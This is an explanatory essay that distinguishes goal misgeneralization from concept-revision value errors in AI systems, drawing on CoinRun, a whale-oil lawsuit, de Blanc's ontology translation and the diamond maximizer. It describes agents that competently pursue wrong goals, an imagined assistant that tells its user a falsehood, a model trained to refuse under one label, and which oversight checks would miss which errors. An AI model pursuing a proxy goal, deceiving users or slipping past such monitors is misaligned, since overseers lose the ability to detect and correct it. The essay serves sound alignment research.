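# Telling concept-revision value errors apart from goal misgeneralization

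## Goals, concepts and distribution shift

Goal misgeneralization and concept-revision value error are two ways for an AI system to depart from the values its designers intended. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a wrong goal during training, and nobody notices because the right goal would lead to the same behaviour there. New inputs later cause the two goals to lead to different behaviour. In a concept-revision value error, the system comes to understand the world better and revises the concepts its goal refers to, and the revised concepts no longer match what people meant. This can happen even if the inputs don't change. Researchers disagree about whether these are two problems or two descriptions of the same one.

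### What a goal is about

A system with a goal needs a way to represent what the goal is about. A system that aims at a clean kitchen, for example, needs a way to represent kitchens and dirt, and some idea of what will happen if it picks up a sponge. Its world model is whatever it uses to represent and predict its surroundings.

People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of how an environment is built or how it changes that helps a system understand, predict or decide. By that definition, even a language model has an implicit world model, since the text it learns to predict is full of events and their consequences. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the term often means only a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

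Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have a model in this narrower sense, even if nobody built one in. They give the agent either-or goals and observe which branch it pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the branch with the better odds, so its choices reveal its estimate of those odds, and an algorithm can use many such choices to recover the probability *P* of each transition. If the agent handles goals of up to *n* steps and falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ, the error in the recovered probability is at most √(2*P*(1−*P*) / ((*n*−1)(1−δ))). For example, if an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the algorithm can recover the probability of a transition with even odds to within 0.1. *General Agents Contain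 World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent observes only in part, and to less general agents.

These theorems start from a list of states that the researchers wrote down. They show that a capable agent has a model, but they reveal little about its ontology, which is the set of features, objects and categories the agent uses to describe the world. Two systems with different ontologies might forecast the weather equally well, one using fronts and the other using a billion parcels of air. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" for the whole model, but the narrower sense is more useful because a system can improve its predictions without changing its categories.

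De Blanc defines a goal as a utility function that assigns a number to each state in the agent's ontology. Suppose an agent wants to hold a room at some temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Its goal is then about atoms, and if it adopts a physics without atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything in its ontology.

The same dependence exists in working systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, a planning agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state from past observations and actions, another predicts how an action will change that state, and the third, the reward model, predicts how much reward a state will bring. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and refines its plan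 towards the sequences that score well. The reward model receives only the estimated state, so a goal held there can't refer to anything the estimate leaves out. Many networks have no such separate parts. Ngo and colleagues think these networks could hold goals implicitly, but they leave open how far present ones do.

### Many goals fit the same data

Designers seldom write a goal directly into a learning system. They reward good behaviour, and the system ends up with a goal that fits the rewards, though usually many goals would fit. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this using two settings of a network's parameters that perform equally well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Training can produce either one, depending on the network's inductive biases and on chance, such as its random initialization.

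Shah and colleagues give the everyday example of an imaginary assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so "book what Alice prefers" and "book restaurants" led to the same bookings, and the assistant could have learned either goal. Then the pandemic arrives and Alice asks for video calls. An assistant with the restaurant goal keeps urging her to go to a restaurant, and in the dialogue they invented, it tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. The assistant may know what Alice would prefer. It understands restaurants, viruses and video calls, and it can still make a booking.

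A concept's extension is the set of cases it applies to. The extension of "dog" is every past, present and future dog. In the assistant's records from before the pandemic, "the place Alice prefers" and "a restaurant" had the same extension. The two concepts differed only in cases the records didn't contain.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. They prove that if two such goals diverge badly in some other situation, and the training method doesn't favor some agents over others when all perform optimally in training, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in that situation. The proof shows only that this can happen. Real training methods do favor some agents over others, and Shah and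 colleagues admit that their framework doesn't predict which goal a system will learn. The two goals also don't have to match perfectly in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that if the situations that separate two goals are rare enough in training, a system can pursue the wrong one throughout and still come close to the best possible score.

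A distribution shift exposes the wrong goal. It is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it receives later. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts such shifts into three kinds. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a vision model that learned from daytime pictures is used at night. In a label shift, the mix of answers changes. In a "concept shift", the right answer for a given input changes.

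Concept shift is easy to confuse with concept revision. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes concept shift as a change in the definition of a label when new knowledge arrives, with the inputs unchanged. The correct labelling changes, though the system may not. In a concept-revision value error, the system's own concept changes, and this can happen even when the people who supplied the labels haven't changed their minds.

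### Incompetence and wrong aims

A system can fail on new inputs by acting incompetently, which is a capability failure, or by competently pursuing the wrong end, which is a goal failure. Shah and colleagues show both with an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner, a bot that knew the order and led the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible, which was a capability failure. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around the obstacles and followed it, collecting repeated penalties even though its inputs included them. This was a goal failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues,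 2022) reports the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure, including one in the video game CoinRun, where the agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect.

Langosco and colleagues roughly match the two failures to two things an agent has to learn: how its environment works and what the reward is for. They argue that goal failures may be more dangerous, because an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents. The sphere experiment supports this on a small scale, since the agent that followed the wrong leader scored worse than one wandering at random would have. Ngo and colleagues add that the usual remedy for incompetence can make goal failures worse. If a planner like PlaNet gets a better model of how actions change the world while its reward model stays biased, it will plan more effectively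 toward the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralization and concept-revision value error are both goal failures, in which the system still plans well but serves the wrong end, so the split between capability and goal does not separate them. Behaviour alone doesn't tell them apart either. Shah and colleagues define a goal by what a system's behaviour is consistent with, and they don't require the system to represent the goal internally. A claim of concept revision is about the system's internals, so stating it requires notation for them.

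### The distinction in Armstrong's notation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses. E is the set of environments in which the model is valid, or valid enough. Q is a probability distribution used to predict some features from others. In the ideal gas law, for instance, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. E covers ordinary temperatures and pressures, where the law roughly holds, and Q is the law itself, which gives the pressure when the other three are known. Armstrong kept the notation loose so that it could cover both Newtonian mechanics and a robot's picture of a factory floor, and describe what happens when a system switches from one model to another.

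In this notation, a goal is a function of the features in F. Goal misgeneralization does not change F. The goal was wrong from the beginning in a region of E that training rarely or never covered, and the system's inputs now come from that region. For example, Alice's assistant has the same categories during the pandemic as before it.

Concept revision changes F or the goal's link to F. The system may drop an old feature, split it into several or redraw its boundary. Or it may keep all its old features, add new ones, and attach the goal to one of the additions. It can then go wrong on the same inputs it previously handled correctly. The scheduler's concept never had the extension its designers intended, while a system that goes wrong through concept revision may have had the right extension and lost it.

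A New York lawsuit of 1818 illustrates this second failure. A state law required the inspection of all fish oils on the market, and the inspector, James Maurice, sued the merchant Samuel Judd over whale oil. The jury had to decide whether a whale is a fish, and Maurice won. The historian Burnett (2009) places the case in the century between the major works of Linnaeus and Darwin, when ideas about the order of nature were changing. Judd asked for a new trial, and while the request was pending, the legislature limited inspection to fish liver oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, the judge took this as implicit confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil and denied Judd's request.

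Suppose a machine had Maurice's job, with orders to inspect fish oil. At first it classifies whales as fish, as the lawmakers apparently did. Then it reads some zoology, reclassifies whales as mammals, and stops inspecting whale oil, although the same barrels still arrive on the same ships. It now understands animals better but does what the lawmakers wanted less well. Its instructions still contain the word "fish", but the internal feature it uses for that word no longer covers whales.

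Whether this counts as an error depends on what the lawmakers wanted. If they had meant "whatever naturalists come to call fish", the machine's change in practice would have corrected a mistake. The judge had to infer their meaning from a later statute. Concept revision is just learning, and most of it harms no one's values. It produces a value error only when the concept's new extension differs from the intended one, and people often haven't decided what they intend for cases they never expected to have to tell apart.

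A modeller has some freedom in choosing F, and can make it large enough at the outset to contain every distinction the system will ever draw. All later learning then counts as a change in Q. Many neural networks formally fit this description, since their designers fix the architecture and training changes only the numbers inside it. So the notation makes it easy to distinguish changes in F from changes in Q, but doesn't prove that the difference is deep. It does help in reading formal work on goal misgeneralization, which tends to assume that F is fixed. Friedl and colleagues represent a distribution shift as a change in the probabilities of certain variables, such as weather reports from a hotter country. They also assume that the agent and its environment share one set of variables, and explicitly exclude cases where the two don't match. Their theorem about ambiguous goals therefore doesn't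 cover a machine that reclassifies whales.

### What an overseer should watch

The distinction matters in practice for an overseer who corrects errors as they come up, because that only works if someone is looking in the right place. A common safeguard is a detector that flags inputs unlike those in the training data and passes them to a person. It has a fair chance of catching the error in Alice's assistant, because a sudden run of requests for video calls looks different from a year of dinners. It would miss the fish-oil machine's error, because the barrels look the way they always did. Another safeguard is to examine the system each time it learns something, for example by running it again on old cases and comparing the answers. That would catch the whale oil at once but miss the restaurant bookings, because the assistant needn't have learned anything new before it went wrong.

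Much of the work on goal misgeneralization has had little reason to consider the second safeguard. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training ends before deployment begins, so the inputs are the natural thing to monitor. Shah and colleagues include one agent that never stops learning, which chops trees for reward in a small grid world, but they also analyse its failure as a shift in the situations it meets. When a system keeps learning in use, a good record on familiar inputs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the system may classify those inputs differently next month.

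## How new inputs expose a wrongly learned goal

Shah and colleagues give an example of goal misgeneralization that is small enough to check by hand, in which an assistant books flights for Alice. The assistant scores each flight by adding up weighted values for its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's own weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all.

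The assistant learns from two of Alice's past choices. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight, which flew at night. Her own weights predict both choices, but so do weights of +1, −5 and +2, which would suit someone who hates stops but enjoys night flights and high fares. If the assistant learns these weights, it will do well on choices like those two. But if Alice later has to choose between two non-stop flights, a cheap one by day and an expensive one at night, the assistant will book the expensive one.

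Shah and colleagues fixed the three features in advance, so the assistant's concepts of "cost" and "night" can't have changed. Only the weights were wrong, and they were wrong from the start. Experiments with neural networks are harder to interpret because nobody specifies a network's features beforehand.

### How a proxy takes hold

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization has two conditions. First, the training environment must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations. Otherwise the agent memorizes a series of moves, and in a new place it fails without pursuing any goal. Second, there must be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. They think both conditions are easy to meet, since almost every real problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

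Whether the agent settles on the proxy then depends mostly on which goal is easier to learn. A proxy has an advantage if it uses simpler features, or if the agent comes across it more often than the real source of reward. Langosco and colleagues think this second advantage may explain how their agent behaved in mazes of keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. When the ratio was reversed in test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

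Finally, the agent receives some new input for which the two goals require different actions. This input may come from the world, from a tester or from the agent's own actions. This can happen even when the agent understands its surroundings correctly. In Friedl and colleagues' theorem about ambiguous goals, the misdirected agent has a correct model of its environment and only its utility function is wrong, so teaching it more about the environment would not correct its goal.

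### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning as a case where an agent trained on a reward *R* earns little of it in a new environment, because the agent still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward *R′*. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. The first is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some goal. This explanation gives the path probability *p*_agt(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), a sum over all the reward functions the agent might have, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. The second is that the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into moves, and a similar sum over rules gives *p*_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and *p*_agt is on average larger than *p*_dev.

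A test of the method used synthetic paths on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's former location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route, it gave 0.0674. The method can therefore distinguish misdirected behaviour from incompetent behaviour, at least on a grid. In larger environments the sums quickly become impossible to compute, and it is hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

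Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system. They call a model capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch, though they describe this account of capability as provisional. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in the test setting: the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, its behaviour isn't consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

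One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the computer asks the user for each unknown before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" It had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Its weights did not change, since the "training" was only text in its prompt.

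Shah and colleagues' definition differs from Langosco and colleagues' mainly in requiring that the system could have achieved the intended goal. If an agent can't do the intended task but competently does something else, Langosco and colleagues would still count that as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Whether a system meets the requirement depends partly on its ontology. The flight assistant could easily be tuned to buy the most expensive ticket, because that takes only new weights. But Shah and colleagues point out that it couldn't be tuned to choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for them. By their definition, then, a system that lacks the features to express the intended goal hasn't misgeneralized its goal. This distinction is less clear for a neural network, because tuning can also create new features.

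*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low" reward in their definition of goal misgeneralization, and that Shah and colleagues don't formally specify a reference value in theirs. Neither definition therefore settles whether a system that does the intended task moderately badly counts as a case of goal misgeneralization.

### CoinRun

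CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

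When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin much more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents find coins anywhere. They also tested the original kind of agent on levels with invisible coins. It scored almost the same as with visible ones, which suggests it was getting its points by bumping into coins on its way to the wall.

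Langosco and colleagues then studied the agent's two parts separately. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training adjusts the actor to fit the critic's estimates. The researchers ran the critic on 950 images from various stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, before passing through it. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it, but the actor reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall, and neither had learned the goal of getting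 the coin. So even a small network may not have a single learned goal.

The agent never trained on the test levels, so its weights stayed the same and it can't have revised a concept between training and test. It is less clear whether the agent had a concept of a coin to begin with. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such an agent might not recognize a coin that is somewhere other than the end of the level. If so, the agent lacked a feature that the intended goal needs, and weighting its existing features better wouldn't have been enough.

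The evidence on this is mixed. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent blind to coins would have, so it may have responded to coins slightly. The agent in Shah and colleagues' test seemed not to respond to them at all. The result from placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels shows that this kind of network can learn to recognize a coin anywhere. It doesn't show that the original agent had learned to, because the agents trained with randomly placed coins had them from the start of training.

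### Which features a goal attaches to

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had left open whether colour or shape mattered, and the network's inductive biases favoured colour. But a test with one pair of objects is weak evidence about how networks generalize.

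Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied many such choices. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second, with 3 million steps for each stage. Part of the analysis also included 190 agents that had trained with a useless "distractor" object in some of their mazes, for a total of 298.

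Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a fourth colour and two more shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. Training had never required consistent preferences between objects, so the agents might have behaved erratically. To test this, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. If two objects have scores *V*_A and *V*_B, the agent should choose A with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400)). They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. One score per object was therefore enough to predict most of an agent's choices in mazes unlike any it had trained on.

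The agents usually followed shape over colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem, but their preference depended on the features involved. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects.

Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage. An early goal could interfere with learning a later one. When an agent trained on a red diamond moved on to a red cross, it came to value red even more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

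Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model. Each object is a list of features φ, and its value to the agent is φ·*Sw*. Here *w* is a short list of numbers that training changes, and *S* is a fixed table of how readily each feature gains value and how much it spills over to others. Training on a goal pushes *w* in a single direction until the goal's value reaches a set level, 1/τ. If the goal already had a value of *v*₀ when the stage began, the result is approximately

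*w* = *w*₀ + [(1/τ − *v*₀) / ‖*S*ᵀφ‖²] *S*ᵀφ

Training on the red cross moves *w* only in the direction of red crosses, so it does little to erase the value of blue or of diamonds. If an agent already values red, it starts with a high *v*₀, so training has only a small gap to close and adds little value to crosses. Using only an agent's training history, the model correctly predicted which object the agent would favour 87.71% of the time. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct 77.28% of the time. These results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

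Brown and Young didn't train the agents on the test mazes, so within a test the ontology was as fixed as in CoinRun. Many of the pairs also combined colours and shapes that the agent had learned to pursue, so it presumably could represent them. In the fitted model, training on diamonds also raises the value of circles, one of the extra shapes, which appeared in no training maze. If an agent started to chase circles, its concept of a diamond had probably been too broad all along, and the circle was the first object to show it. An observer might think instead that the concept had changed.

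The changes between the two training stages are harder to interpret, because an agent's weights changed then and its features could have changed with them. The model keeps *S* fixed throughout training and predicts choices well, which is some evidence that the features stayed roughly the same. But it models behaviour, so it might work just as well for an agent whose internal features had shifted.

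### The same questions under two labels

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a sharper split in a language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct. They put a label, A or B, in front of each of a set of multiple-choice school science questions, using the same questions with both labels.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, which shows which policy the model is following. After this stage, the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers but never the choice of name.

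The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and under label B it fell from 0.40 to 0. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model became Bob and stopped answering under label A. They got the same pattern with three other language models. (Accuracy under label A might have been expected to double, as the chance of answering as Alice did. The researchers think it didn't because they always took the model's likeliest answer, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60.)

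The model could presumably still do the task under label B, since the questions were identical and the original Gemma model got 65.1% of them right before any of this training. That fits Shah and colleagues' capability condition. But the researchers planted the refusals on purpose, so the experiment shows that training can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but not how often this happens by itself.

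After training, the model behaves differently under labels A and B because the inputs differ, while the weights stay fixed. The model could already tell the labels apart, because its fine-tuning had depended on them. But when accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, the questions stayed the same and the model changed. An overseer who reran old cases after each update would therefore see what looks like a concept revision. Barzdukas and colleagues explain the fall more simply: training changed how often the model used each of two policies it already had. The names support this explanation, since Bob disappeared just as accuracy under label B collapsed. A new error on an old input is therefore not enough to show that a concept has changed.

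### Can behaviour show which goal a system learned?

All these experiments infer a goal from what a system does. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that this can't establish which goal a system learned, or whether it learned one at all. In an interview that Hadshar cites, Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the paper by Shah and colleagues, called the current examples "behavioral goal misgeneralization" and said that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

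A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level might have the goal of going right or of reaching the wall, or it might want the coin and expect to find it there. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other proxies could explain the agent's behaviour, and they used the permeable wall to rule one of them out. More tests can rule out more goals, but only up to a point. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what can be inferred from its past behaviour about how it will act in new environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent pursued it optimally and generalized perfectly, and the experimenter could observe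 everything and freely design new environments. These conditions are far from being met for either the CoinRun agent or Gemma.

Hadshar also replies that if a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it. This seems right if the worry is harm, but it is less helpful for telling goal misgeneralization apart from concept revision, which happens inside the system.

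The better reply is to look inside the system. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree that people can read. The agent trained in a small world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, and it solved the task consistently. Reading the tree revealed, without a specially designed test, that the agent had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall. This supports Krakovna's caution, since the tree contained a rule that happened to lead to the goal but nothing that represented the goal.

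Neural networks are much harder to read, but *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identified 11 channels, or groups of internal values, that seemed to track the position of the cheese in a maze. When the researchers edited these channels to indicate another square, the agent became more likely to go there. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave the path to the chosen square an average normalized probability of 0.647, and editing all 11 raised it to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other, undiscovered ways of tracking it. This is more direct evidence than anything from CoinRun that a network's features include the object its designers care about.

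*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that probing a network for goals depends on assumptions about what its internal states mean, and that both behavioural and internal methods assume researchers can list the possible goals. A probe can also learn the wrong feature, just as an agent can learn the wrong goal. If researchers train a "coin detector" on levels where the coin is always beside the wall, it may detect the wall instead.

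## How a better world model can change what a goal picks out

When the fish-oil machine read some zoology, it adopted a model that sorts animals by how they breathe and breed, because that model predicts more about them than its old one. But the old concept of fish has no exact counterpart in the new model, so something has to determine which of the new concepts the machine's orders refer to.

The machine could follow the word "fish" and inspect the oil of whatever zoologists call fish. It could follow the word's old extension and inspect the oil of fish, whales and porpoises, a grouping the new zoology doesn't use. It could keep its old classifier and use it only for inspections. Or it could guess that the lawmakers wanted to protect buyers from bad oil, and start inspecting linseed oil as well. More zoology won't help it choose, because all four options are consistent with the same facts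 about animals. A neural network may never make a distinct choice among them. Further training changes its features, and a goal that depends on those features may change too.

The choice of world model often makes no difference to what a goal picks out. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates the form of a goal from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form is the numbers that a reward function assigns, and the meaning is the preference between ways of acting that those numbers express. Doubling every reward changes the form but not the meaning. Some changes to a world model are also harmless. For example, someone who knows all the bike paths in a town can leave them out when planning a drive, because cars can't use them, so the best route stays the same.

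By this standard, a revision is safe if the old and new models rank the available actions in the same way. But the rankings may match only because no case has come up yet where they would differ. For example, if an inland town has never received whale oil, its inspector could reclassify whales and the inspections would stay the same until the first barrel arrived.

### Translating a goal between small models

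De Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal across automatically. Call the old ontology *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. The agent's utility function *U* covers only the states of *O*₀, but the agent now believes *O*₁. If a map φ translates states of *O*₁ into states of *O*₀, the agent can value a new state by translating it back and applying *U*. The translated goal is *U*∘φ. The map is stochastic, which means that it sends each new state *s*₁ to a probability distribution over old states *s*₀. The value of a new state is therefore an average:

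(*U*∘φ)(*s*₁) = Σ φ(*s*₀ | *s*₁) *U*(*s*₀)

The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. φ should match the models perfectly if they are identical apart from their labels, and nearly perfectly if they are nearly identical.

Both models are very simple, and each has a finite list of hidden states. When the agent takes an action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving to each state. A second table, *A*, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The two models have the same possible actions and observations, so they can be compared on that basis.

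De Blanc's criterion is that each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's table, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹, which needn't be a true inverse. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best maps minimize the total:

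Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

(The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. The printed formula has an extra factor in each, which makes the matrices the wrong size.)

De Blanc tested this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places in a row. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searched for a map from the new places to the old ones, starting from random maps and improving them in small steps. The best map from ten runs matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the middle place, with a probability of 0.503 for the old second place and 0.496 for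 the old third. Only the old right end had any utility, so the translated goal assigns a utility of 1 to the new right end and 0 to everywhere else.

Most people would want that answer, but the example is easy because the agent can see the right end in both models. Suppose the goal had been to stand at the old third place. The translated goal would give 1 to the new fourth place and 0.496 to the middle, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if its designers wanted it one step from a door at the right end, but if they wanted it under a lamp two steps from the left end, it should have gone to the middle. Neither model contains the designers' reason, so comparing the models could not reveal it.

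The translation also loses information. De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true for the two ends, but the new middle place comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either neighbour.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also always returns the best map it can find, even if no good map exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) sets a stricter condition for translating between two models of a person's beliefs, requiring the translated values to give exactly the same results as the originals. A translation can fail this condition, which would at least show that something had gone wrong. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions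 that guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts.

Designers could avoid translating the goal by defining it in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent. A signal is only a proxy for that world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

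### The diamond maximizer

A thought experiment about an agent with unlimited computing power shows what can happen if the goal isn't translated at all. The agent tries to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, which seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), takes the example from the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

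Suppose the designers of an agent meant to make diamonds know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. Every hypothesis the agent can consider describes a universe of classical atoms, in which carbon is a basic kind of thing. When the agent sees the results of quantum physics experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. The simplest explanation left is that a huge computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours.

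A wider range of hypotheses wouldn't help if the goal stayed the same. Suppose the agent can now consider universes made of quarks, and correctly gives them nearly all of its probability. Its utility function still counts only carbon atoms that have no parts, so it finds no diamonds in a quark universe, whatever the agent does. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = *P*(quarks) × 0 + *P*(atoms) × (expected diamonds if the agent does *a* in a universe of basic atoms)

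The first term is zero for every action, so only the second can affect the agent's choice. If *P*(atoms) is one in a billion, every action scores a billionth of what it would if the agent were certain of classical atoms, but the ranking of the actions is the same. So the agent acts as if it had never learned about quarks, even though it understands physics correctly.

This example depends on a goal written by hand in terms of a model's most basic objects. A realistic agent would probably describe the world at several levels, as an engineer thinks about wings when designing an aircraft and about molecules when choosing the paint. It could learn about quarks and keep its concept of diamond, but it would still have to work out which arrangements of quarks count as diamond.

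### Rebinding and edge cases

When an agent whose goal is to make diamonds learns nuclear physics, the sensible response is to decide that a carbon atom was an atom with six protons all along, and to carry on making diamonds. Attaching an existing goal to the concepts of a new ontology in this way is called utility rebinding. It takes more than looking up the facts, because a finer ontology contains distinctions that the old goal did not cover.

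Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, for example, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, though it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. A crystal of carbon-14 is a diamond if the agent rebinds "carbon" to "six protons", but not if it rebinds it to "six protons and six neutrons". The two definitions agree on about 99% of natural carbon, and the agent could know everything about neutrons without learning which one to use. A jeweller might accept the crystal, while someone who wanted a stone to last forever would not. De Blanc's method could make this choice without anyone noticing, because if φ sends both kinds of atom to the old concept "carbon", *U*∘φ gives them the same value.

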